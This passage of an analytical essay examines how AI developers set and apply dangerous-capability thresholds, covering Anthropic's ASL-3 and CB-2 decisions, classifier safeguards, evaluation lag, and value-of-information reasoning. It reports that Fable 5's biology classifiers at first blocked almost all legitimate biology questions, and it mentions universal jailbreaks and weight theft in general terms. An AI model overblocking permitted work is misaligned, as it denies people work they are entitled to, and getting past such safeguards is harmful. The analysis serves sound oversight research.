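Both models scored below the line, so neither result proved danger. But the range for Opus 4 extends past the line to 76%, while the range for Sonnet 4 ends at 53%. If the ± marks a 95% interval and we treat the 25% as exact, then based on this test alone there is about a 15% chance that the true figure for Opus 4 was above the line, and almost no chance for Sonnet 4.

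The trial measured how well people could plan, which is easier than carrying out the plan. Even with Opus 4, every participant made critical errors. Anthropic also weighed other tests and the experts' opinions in making its decision.

### What the safeguards covered

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users and Claude write and block dangerous answers as they appear. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden requests, clearly harmless requests, and requests that were relevant to weapons but might be legitimate.

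The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's protections. Experts had told Anthropic that AI would add most to the danger by helping with long projects that need many exchanges. Someone who tricked the model once would gain little, so the company did not try to block every commonly available fact. It offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, watched for them on public forums and black markets, and planned to fix them within days or weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

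ASL-3 also included protections against theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated groups without state backing. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights. The company also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weights are a very large file, so this limit gives staff more time to notice and stop a theft.

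The policy also required Anthropic to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, before it released Opus 4, and the company said it had done so. Anthropic would keep testing the model, and if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, it could return the model to ASL-2 and remove or adjust the protections. The announcement gave no date for reaching a conclusion.

### Whether anyone settled the question

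Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know how skilled potential attackers were. Experts disagreed about the importance of practical know-how, the skill that people pick up in a laboratory and cannot easily get from text. The tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

In the meantime, ASL-3 had become the default for any model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. Anthropic compared models using automated tests and kept its expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2, so it did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. This was a sensible use of the testing budget, because a trial was unlikely to change the safeguards on a stronger model. But the company also collected less of the evidence that could have answered the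 original question.

The mid-2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices is the closest thing to an independent answer. It found no significant benefit from AI but could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

Newer models then made the question about Opus 4 less important. In September 2026, Anthropic judged in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its latest model had the capability. This supports the decision to prepare early, since the company had run the safeguards for more than a year by the time it was confident that a model needed them. The judgment does not show that Opus 4 had the capability sixteen months earlier.

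### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code to complete tasks for a user. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a system has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but chose to treat it as High as a precaution. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations automatically and acting against the accounts of people who misused it. OpenAI took the same approach the following month with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

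Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had shown that its system was dangerous, but both released it with safeguards designed for a dangerous one. OpenAI described its rating as a choice, whereas Anthropic's policy had a rule for models whose status was unclear. Anthropic also described its decision as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allowed. Outsiders can predict what a company will do more easily if it is following a rule, because a company that chose caution once may choose differently when a competitor is ahead.

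### Biology judgements in autumn 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is close to the old threshold for ASL-3. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company had stopped debating whether its strongest models had CB-1 capabilities, but had not settled whether they had CB-2 capabilities.

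Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and three weeks later reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. It explained in the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026) that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the general-use versions of its top models.

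In November, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. People used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths, and graders marked their reports. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were.

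The time saved nearly doubled in seven weeks, while feasibility stayed low. Which matters more depends on the danger CB-2 is meant to cover. If the danger is that AI could replace an expert's judgement, the feasibility score is more relevant, and it supports Anthropic's position. If the danger is that AI could help a team that has the judgement but lacks time, the hours saved are more worrying.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed the threshold. But each new model does slightly better, and each time Anthropic decides that the improvement is not enough. He expects someone to eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses, and doubts that this kind of testing would reveal such a sudden jump in advance.

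There are good reasons for that doubt. A better scaffold, or a user who supplies the missing judgement, could overcome a weakness even if the model stayed the same. Small changes in reliability also compound over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a project needs ten independent steps to succeed, increasing the chance of success on each step from 70% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from about 3% to 35%. Testers who scored only whole projects might see almost no success until shortly before the jump, even though success on individual steps had been rising gradually.

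The doubt is less serious for the public version, Fable 5.2, because Anthropic puts strong biology safeguards on it. Only organisations Anthropic has approved can use Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. A missed jump would therefore be dangerous mainly if the safeguards failed, if someone stole the weights, or if an approved user had bad intentions.

### The company judges itself

Anthropic wrote the thresholds, chose the tests, ran most of them itself and decided what the results meant. The company also benefits from finding that a model falls short of CB-2, since reaching that threshold would presumably bring more work and more restrictions.

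Outside testers provide some check, but not necessarily on the question at issue. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to test Opus 5.5 before its release. It looked at whether the model would speed up AI research, and did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 went against its short-term interests. Classifiers cost money to run and annoy customers, so a company that cared only about sales would have been more likely to declare the model safe. The precautionary ratings are therefore more believable than the favourable ones, but they are still weak evidence of danger, because a company may also gain from a reputation for having powerful models.

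California's SB 53 has given companies' promises some legal force. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of them. However, it is unclear what would count as a violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and a promise to do something "as appropriate" is hard to break.

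### Vague and changing thresholds

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard is not the only reason for the low scores.

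All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would be measured. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. However, Stelling and colleagues assessed only written frameworks, and they acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

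Mowshowitz has the same complaint about CB-2 and wants to know what score would have triggered it. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether a model came close, and the company can raise the standard each time without noticing.

But a precise number can also mislead. Opus 4 scored 2.53 in the planning trial, below the threshold of 2.8, so a company that applied the threshold mechanically would have released it under ASL-2. Anthropic was more cautious because it considered the margin of error and the experts' views. A threshold works better as a point where a company must act than as permission to do nothing below it. The company could still use its judgement to act sooner, but it would have to publicly explain any decision not to act.

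Anthropic has revised its policy several times. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning, by the time it reached ASL-3. It later dropped the promise in that form. When it released Opus 4, its policy contained broad ASL-4 thresholds but not the detailed warning tests. The company regarded the 2023 policy as outdated.

Anthropic adopted the third version of the policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, part of a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on judging the overall risk. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its safeguards as well as its models' abilities. The new approach suits a company that cannot tell exactly what its models can do, because it can argue that the risk is low even if a capability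 is present. But the approach also makes the burden of proof less clear. Failing to rule out a capability once led directly to stronger protections, whereas the company can now judge the overall risk to be low while a good deal of doubt remains.

Anthropic changed its thresholds again in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month lists updates to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research, where the company was close to its factor-of-two limit. In February it had considered whether Opus 4.6 could help well-resourced groups produce new weapons. By September it was considering whether Mythos 5.1 could functionally replace rare experts. Replacing an expert sounds harder than helping a well-resourced group, so readers cannot assume that the two judgements applied the same standard.

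Some changes are reasonable. Anthropic chose to focus on chemical and biological weapons because lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to making them, whereas people who want nuclear or radiological weapons mostly lack materials. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a record of their changes and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

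### Will the precautions ever end?

A precaution adopted under uncertainty can last indefinitely if nobody tries to resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to one model as a provisional measure, then made it the default for all models at least as capable. In July 2026 it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 5, reasoning that the model was no riskier than Mythos 5 in this area.

The safeguards did not spread to every model, however. In February 2026, Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer and smaller model, were still under ASL-2. Anthropic also dropped or narrowed parts of the package in light of experience. It put less effort into reviewing conversations after they ended, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. From November 2025, it granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who needed them, instead of to everyone there. Later models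 turned out to have the capability, so keeping the safeguards is now easier to justify than the original decision was.

An expiry date on the Opus 4 decision might still have helped, because Anthropic would then have had to run a better test or give new reasons for keeping the protections.

### The cost to legitimate users

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that set off the model's safeguards to an older, less capable model. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But the safeguards initially caught almost all questions about biology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The effect therefore varied widely between users, and a biologist could hardly use the new model for work even though a programmer might never have noticed the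 safeguards.

Anthropic defended the caution by saying that Fable 5 could beat experts at some biology tasks, and that its tests had shown the model could give someone trying to make a weapon significant help they could not get elsewhere. Biology is also hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that its classifiers follow, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the older model by about 85%. People could ask about their symptoms or lab results far more easily, but Fable 5 still would not help with sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the original blocking was unnecessary, or at least that Anthropic came to think so within two months.

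Exemptions reduce the burden on researchers who can get them. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them, as did government staff with security clearances. A student or a scientist at a small laboratory may find it harder to qualify. Vetting also has to account for possible misuse by people with real scientific credentials. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The scientists' intent is unclear from that description, and such uncertainty makes it hard to write a filter that blocks only the people it should.

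## When is it better to wait and watch than to act at once?

Biologists could hardly use Claude Fable 5 until Anthropic loosened its filters two months after release. To avoid this problem, a developer might study its model first and add protection only if it finds a need. The threshold rule for precautions does not cover this choice, because it compares acting now with never acting.

### What information is worth

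Suppose there is a 10% probability that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does and nobody adds protection, the expected loss is 100. Protection costs 6 and prevents the whole loss. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10% of 100, or 10, which is more than the cost of protection, so a developer who has to decide today should add it.

Nine times out of ten, though, that money is wasted. If the developer could find out at once and for certain whether the model has the capability, it would pay for protection only when the model has it. That happens 10% of the time, so the average cost would be 0.6. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 6 − 0.6 = 5.4. This is the value of information, or how much better we can expect a decision to turn out if we learn something before making it.

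A less reliable study is worth much less. Suppose it has a 50% chance of detecting the capability if the model has it, and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls from 10% to 5.3%. Protection is worth buying only above 6%, so the developer leaves it out. The average cost is then

0.1 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 100) = 5.3

which makes the study worth only 0.7. If its chance of detection were 30%, finding nothing would lower the probability only to 7.2%. The developer would buy protection whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing, however carefully the researchers had carried it out.

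These calculations need a starting probability, and people may not agree on one. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need one when researchers have already measured a policy's effect in an experiment. The method uses the estimated effect and its standard error to calculate an "A-value", the most it is worth paying for more evidence. It picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a choice could turn out than the best one available. The weaker the evidence, the higher the A-value. If two experiments have the same p-value, the more precise one has the lower A-value, because a wrong decision would do less damage. The method is less useful when the worst case is a disaster that no experiment can include.

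### Keeping an option open

Information is useful only to people who can still act on it. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) applied this idea to decisions about developing wild land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that could be cleared for farmland. The owner can keep the forest this year and still clear it next year, but cannot undo the clearing.

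Suppose, with invented numbers, that the farm is worth 100 if the owner clears the land now and 90 if she clears it next year. The forest has a 30% chance of being worth 200, perhaps because it contains a plant that yields a drug, and a 70% chance of being worth 40. Its average value is 88, so if she had to make a final decision today, she should clear it. But if she will know next year what the forest is worth, she can wait, then keep it if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 40. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 90 = 123 on average, which is 23 more than clearing now. This difference is the quasi-option value, the gain from delaying a decision that cannot be reversed.

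The owner is only choosing the option with the highest average outcome, so this works even if she is not cautious by temperament. But she has to learn something by waiting. Otherwise, she just loses a year of farming. Likewise, a government gains nothing by waiting for evidence about AI that companies keep private.

Option value may also matter less than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified keeping more forest, but made much less difference than basic estimates such as how much the forests benefit other countries.

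### Permanent harm and permanent rules

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) shows that, unlike in the forest example, doing nothing can close off options. If pollution in a lake passes a certain point, another species may take the place of the trout, and the trout may never return even if the water becomes clean again. Option value favours acting early here, because an authority that controls the pollution now can allow it to resume if the lake proves safe, but cannot bring back the trout if it waits too long. Similarly, a developer that holds back a model's weights can publish them later, but cannot recall the copies once they are published.

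Acting can be irreversible too. Nobody can recover the money spent on a water treatment plant if the lake turns out to have been safe. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that such unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait, while irreparable damage is a reason to act sooner.

Pindyck's simplest model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. In it, a government can pay once to end emissions for good, while estimates of the damage from pollution drift up and down over the years. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy is worthwhile once the estimated damage reaches a certain threshold. Pindyck multiplies that threshold by γ / (γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the estimates drift. With a discount rate of 4%, no overall trend and a typical drift of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until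 the estimated damage is twice the ordinary threshold. The multiplier rises as future damage becomes more uncertain.

That result depends on the policy being permanent. Sims argues in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often matter more in environmental policy than the irreversibility of the damage. This may not hold for an AI capability that could cause a catastrophe, but it is a reason to treat a law that is hard to repeal differently from a filter that a developer can quickly switch off.

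### Waiting for a study

Now suppose that the developer in the first example can order a perfect study for 0.5, but has to wait for the result. If the model has the capability, there is a 10% chance that the harm happens before the study is finished. The expected cost of waiting has three parts:

- The study costs 0.5 whatever it finds.
- There is a 10% × 10% = 1% chance that the capability is present and the harm comes first. This adds 1% of 100, or 1.
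- There is a 10% × 90% = 9% chance that the capability is present and the study finds it in time. The developer then buys protection, which adds 9% of 6, or 0.54.

The average loss from waiting is therefore 2.04, compared with 6 for acting now, but waiting means accepting a 1% chance of the disaster. If a developer considered the disaster five times as bad, with a loss of 500, the average loss from waiting would be 6.04 and the developer would have no reason to prefer it.

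The advantage also shrinks if the harm is likely to come sooner. If h is the chance that a danger that is present strikes first, waiting and acting cost the same when

0.5 + 0.1 × (100h + 6(1 − h)) = 6

This simplifies to 94h = 49, so h is about 52%. Above that, the developer should act at once.

The quality of the study matters even more. Suppose it detects the capability only half the time. If the harm has not already happened and the study finds nothing, the developer leaves out the protection and, if the capability is there after all, suffers the full loss. The expected cost of waiting is then

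0.5 + 0.1 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 100)) = 6.27

and acting now is slightly better.

| Chance that the study detects the capability | Cost of waiting if h is 10% | Value of h above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 52% |
| 90% | 2.9 | 47% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 4% |

A developer with a good study can therefore reasonably wait even when the danger is fairly pressing, but waiting on a poor study makes sense only if harm is very unlikely in the meantime.

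### How tests fall behind

Developers have to watch a series of AI models, each more capable than the last. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of how closely tests track this growth in capability.

They assume that dangers can be ranked on a single scale, from mild to severe, and that each test looks for a particular level. Tests are better at detecting some levels than others, but a test never detects a level that the AI has not reached. The testers estimate the AI's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

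If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate k, the chance that they miss a crossing of the danger threshold is

e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

An AI one level past the threshold has a 14% chance of going unnoticed if k is 2, and a 61% chance if k is 0.5.

Because tests can miss a danger but cannot invent one, the estimate is always too low on average. Bova and colleagues call this gap bias, and it soon settles at about 1/k, which is half a level for the stronger tests and two levels for the weaker ones. The other problem is lag, the time between an AI crossing the threshold and a test revealing it. In their illustration, danger rises by one level per time step, the scale runs from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at 5:

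| Tests | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average lag when noticed (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above | 40% | 1.27 |

The average lag is shorter in the last row than in the second only because it leaves out crossings that nobody notices, and the last row has four times as many of them. An evaluator who reported only the average lag would make the worse tests look better.

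In the developer's calculation, waiting becomes less attractive when the lag is longer, because harm is more likely to come first, and when a crossing is missed, because detection is less likely.

Competition between developers makes these problems worse. A company that releases a product first can win users who then attract others, so it has a reason to keep testing short. Bova and colleagues simulated spending on new tests that starts high and then falls quickly. The estimates improve at first because the early money paid for tests of dangers that AI had not yet reached. Later, AI outgrows those tests. The estimates suddenly become heavily biased just past the threshold, and the tests will probably never show that AI has crossed it. By then, the good early results may have persuaded people that they understand the dangers. Faster progress also leaves less time to build the next set of tests.

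The simulation assumes this fall in spending, based on earlier theories of technology races, so it is not evidence that companies have cut their testing. Bova and colleagues also did not fit their model to any real tests, which can give false alarms, and real dangers do not all fit on one scale. The model is more useful for showing how a testing programme can fail than for predicting how long a particular lag will be. It also suggests that starting late puts testers at a disadvantage, because they have to build more tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger has been growing.

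### The ProtecT trial

The British ProtecT trial compared monitoring prostate cancer with treating it immediately. The cancer often grows so slowly that it never harms the patient, while treatment can cause lasting side effects. Between 1999 and 2009, the trial tested 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Of the 2,664 found to have cancer that had not spread, 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring.

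Men in the monitoring group had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A rise of at least 50% within twelve months, or any concern from the patient or doctor, led to a review, which could result in more tests or treatment. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported what had happened after a median of 15 years:

| | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
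|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread (metastases) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy by the end | 61% | 90% | 92% |

After 15 years, deaths from prostate cancer were rare in every group, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But waiting did some harm, because the cancer spread in about twice as many men in the monitored group as in each of the other groups.

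Waiting also had benefits. About 39% of the monitored men had avoided surgery and radiotherapy, and 24% of the group were alive without any treatment for the cancer. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports that, compared with monitoring, surgery did more harm to sexual function and continence, and radiotherapy did more harm to sexual and bowel function.

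The result on deaths is less conclusive than it looks, because only 45 men died of the disease and the 95% confidence interval runs from surgery cutting the death rate by about two thirds to raising it by more than a third. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of the evidence, warns that the lack of a difference in deaths does not prove the options are equivalent in other respects, and notes that doctors in the trial relied mainly on PSA and did not have the scans now used to choose and follow patients. *Active Surveillance in Low- and Intermediate-Risk Prostate Cancer* pooled 29 more varied studies with 46,318 patients and estimated that 98.9% of monitored men did not die of prostate cancer within ten years, and that 54% went that long without treatment.

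The trial also shows how hard it can be to stick to a plan to wait. About 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, often with no sign that the cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues think that patients' or doctors' anxiety was probably the reason. Yet doctors had underestimated the danger at the start. They classed about three quarters of the cancers as low-risk, but by newer methods, up to 34% of the men were at intermediate or high risk.

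### Where change is fast

Monitoring worked as well as it did partly because prostate cancer usually takes many years to kill, and the doctors tested patients every few months. If one test missed a change, the next would often still catch it in time. Even after the cancer had spread, some men lived for another 10 to 20 years, and new drugs became available in that time.

AI developers have less room for error, because a noticeably better model can follow the last one within weeks. An annual evaluation would miss several models, and by the time a year-long study ends, people may no longer use the model it tested.

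Suppose the danger in the developer's case, if present, has a 10% chance of striking in each three-month period. It then has a 34% chance of striking before a one-year study is finished, and that chance passes 52% at about 21 months. A study that long is too slow to justify leaving the model unprotected, even if the study is perfect. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a climate exercise. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may come soon.

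AI differs from the medical case in other ways. Surgery was already available when a monitored patient needed it, whereas a developer may have to invent a safeguard or spend months building it. The patients had agreed to take part and bore the risk themselves, but the victims of a dangerous model may never have heard of it. Doctors could also compare hundreds of monitored men with hundreds of treated ones to see whether waiting was a mistake, but the world responds to each new AI model only once, so no such comparison is possible.

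ProtecT is therefore good evidence that careful monitoring can be a reasonable alternative to immediate treatment, but it is not evidence that monitoring is safe when the danger can grow faster than people can detect it and respond.

### Preparing while watching

There are usually options between full protection and none. Pindyck notes that governments can usually begin with policies of limited scope. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of how firms adopt AI, adds a small trial to the usual choice between investing and waiting. In the model, a firm that only waits sees how AI improves but learns nothing about using it in its own business. A firm that runs a pilot has to pay for it, but learns how to use AI and can still decide not to invest further.

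People can also learn some facts about an AI system only by using it. METR's confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had not automated a dangerous field of research rested partly on months of public use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes this learning by doing from learning by waiting. Learning by doing could spread a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, but waiting delays the benefits.

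Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a "speed limit", a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in a given period, which the regulator raises as evidence of safety comes in. In their model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator but takes more risk than society would want. The cap stops the company from going too fast but lets it go slower if it privately learns something worrying. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences they consider. The proof does not determine where to set the cap, and they leave open whether AI needs one yet.

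A developer can also get protection ready without switching it on. In the earlier example, protection worked as soon as the developer paid for it. Suppose instead that it takes three months to build, the perfect study also takes three months, and a danger that is present has a 10% chance of striking in each three-month period. Of the 6 that protection costs, 0.5 is for building it and 5.5 is for running it, including the inconvenience to users. The developer can commit to protection now, wait for the study before building anything, or build during the study and switch the protection on only if the study finds the capability:

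| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to protection now | 6 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 | 7.0 |
| Study first, then build if needed | 0.5 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × (6 + 10)) | 2.9 |
| Build during the study | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 5.5) | 2.5 |

Building early has the lowest expected loss because it removes the second three months of exposure, even though the developer will waste the 0.5 nine times out of ten. Anthropic similarly prepared its ASL-3 protections early.

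Waiting still leaves a 1% chance that the harm happens during the study. If that is too high, the developer can keep the model from the public until the result arrives, or release it with temporary protection. Suppose the protection is already built and costs 1 to run during the study and 4.5 afterwards. Switching it on at once and removing it if the study finds nothing would cost 1.95 on average: 0.5 for the study, 1 for the temporary protection and an average of 0.45 for keeping it on afterwards. Leaving it off during the study would cost an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 4.5), or about 1.9. Temporary protection therefore avoids the 1% chance of disaster for almost the same average cost, provided that the developer removes the protection if the study finds nothing.

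## What should be watched, and what should trigger action?

A developer that builds a safeguard early but leaves it off still has to decide when to turn it on. It needs something to measure, a threshold for acting, and a way to learn in time that the threshold has been reached.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is something people can observe to learn about a capability they cannot observe directly. A useful indicator changes before the capability becomes dangerous. It is also much more likely to appear if the capability is present or close than if it is not, and it is hard to change without changing the capability itself.

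Suppose an institute puts a 20% probability on a new model being able to help novices make a biological weapon. It could give the model a written biology test. If 90% of models with the ability would score well, but so would 80% of models without it, a high score has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 and raises the probability to 22%. Or the institute could watch novices try harmless laboratory work with the model's help. If novices would do clearly better with the help than without it for 80% of models that have the ability and 10% of models that lack it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability to 67%. But the laboratory trial takes months and the written test takes an afternoon, so the institute could use the test to decide which models need the trial.

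People are also more tempted to game an indicator once something depends on it. A developer has a reason to keep its score low if a high score brings burdensome restrictions, and to push it up if a high score brings customers. Keeping the test tasks secret makes both harder, and so does having someone other than the developer run them.

### If-then commitments and signposts

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described a way to decide in advance what action an observation should trigger. A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they are not ready. One of his examples is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach that point can still agree on what should happen if it does, and the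 commitment places little burden on the developer if it never does.

Developers' capability thresholds work in much the same way, going by the description in a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. But the thresholds have often been vague, and a commitment to act if a condition is met is only as reliable as the test for that condition.

Planners of flood defences and water supplies have worked on the same problem for longer. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty and tries it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners work out under what conditions each policy would stop meeting its goals, and which policies could replace it. They then choose what to monitor (signposts) and the values at which they will take the next step (triggers).

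Suppose a dike protects the land until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, the sea rises by one centimetre a year, and a new dike takes 20 years to build. The sea level is the signpost, the thing the planner watches. The trigger for starting work on the new dike is a rise of 30 centimetres, because waiting for 50 would leave the land exposed for 20 years.

### Where to set the trigger

The sea in this example rises by the same amount each year, but measures of AI capability often grow by the same percentage. If an indicator doubles every T months, and the total delay between a model reaching the trigger and the safeguards working is D months, then

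trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−D/T)

The delay includes the lead time, which is the time needed to put a safeguard in place once that is decided, and the time people take to measure, report and discuss the result. Suppose the indicator doubles every 3.6 months, the safeguards take six months and reporting takes two. The delay is then eight months, or 2.2 doublings, so the trigger should be set at about a fifth of the dangerous level. If a committee looks at the figures only once a quarter, a result may wait another three months, which lowers the trigger to about an eighth.

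| Delays allowed for | Total delay | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Building safeguards | 6 months | 31% |
| The same, plus reporting | 8 months | 21% |
| The same, plus a quarterly review | 11 months | 12% |
| The same, plus a month to confirm the result | 12 months | 10% |

The right trigger level depends heavily on how fast the indicator grows. With a delay of 11 months, the trigger would be at 34% of the dangerous level if the indicator doubled every seven months, but at 2% if it doubled every two. A trigger at 2% would probably go off for models that nobody considers dangerous. Shortening the delay would often be better. If the developer did most of the work in advance and needed only two months to finish the safeguards, a trigger set at 12% could move up to 26%.

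Capabilities also rise in jumps as new models come out. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, came out only two and a half months after a model with a time horizon of about five hours. That is a 2.4-fold increase, compared with the 1.6-fold increase expected from a steady doubling every 3.6 months. A trigger needs some margin because a new model may skip past it.

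### What METR's time horizon measures

Since 2025 the best-known indicator of AI progress has been METR's time horizon. METR hires skilled people to attempt a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

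where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k is 1, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may also be far from 50%. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

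The time horizon was a good indicator at first. It rose steadily, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and people outside the field could understand its units.

### How an indicator wears out

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects where guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%, so at that stage the test could barely distinguish a weak model from random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and two later models scored 88.7% and 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

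METR can postpone this by adding longer tasks. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times the estimate, and the new tasks cut this to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

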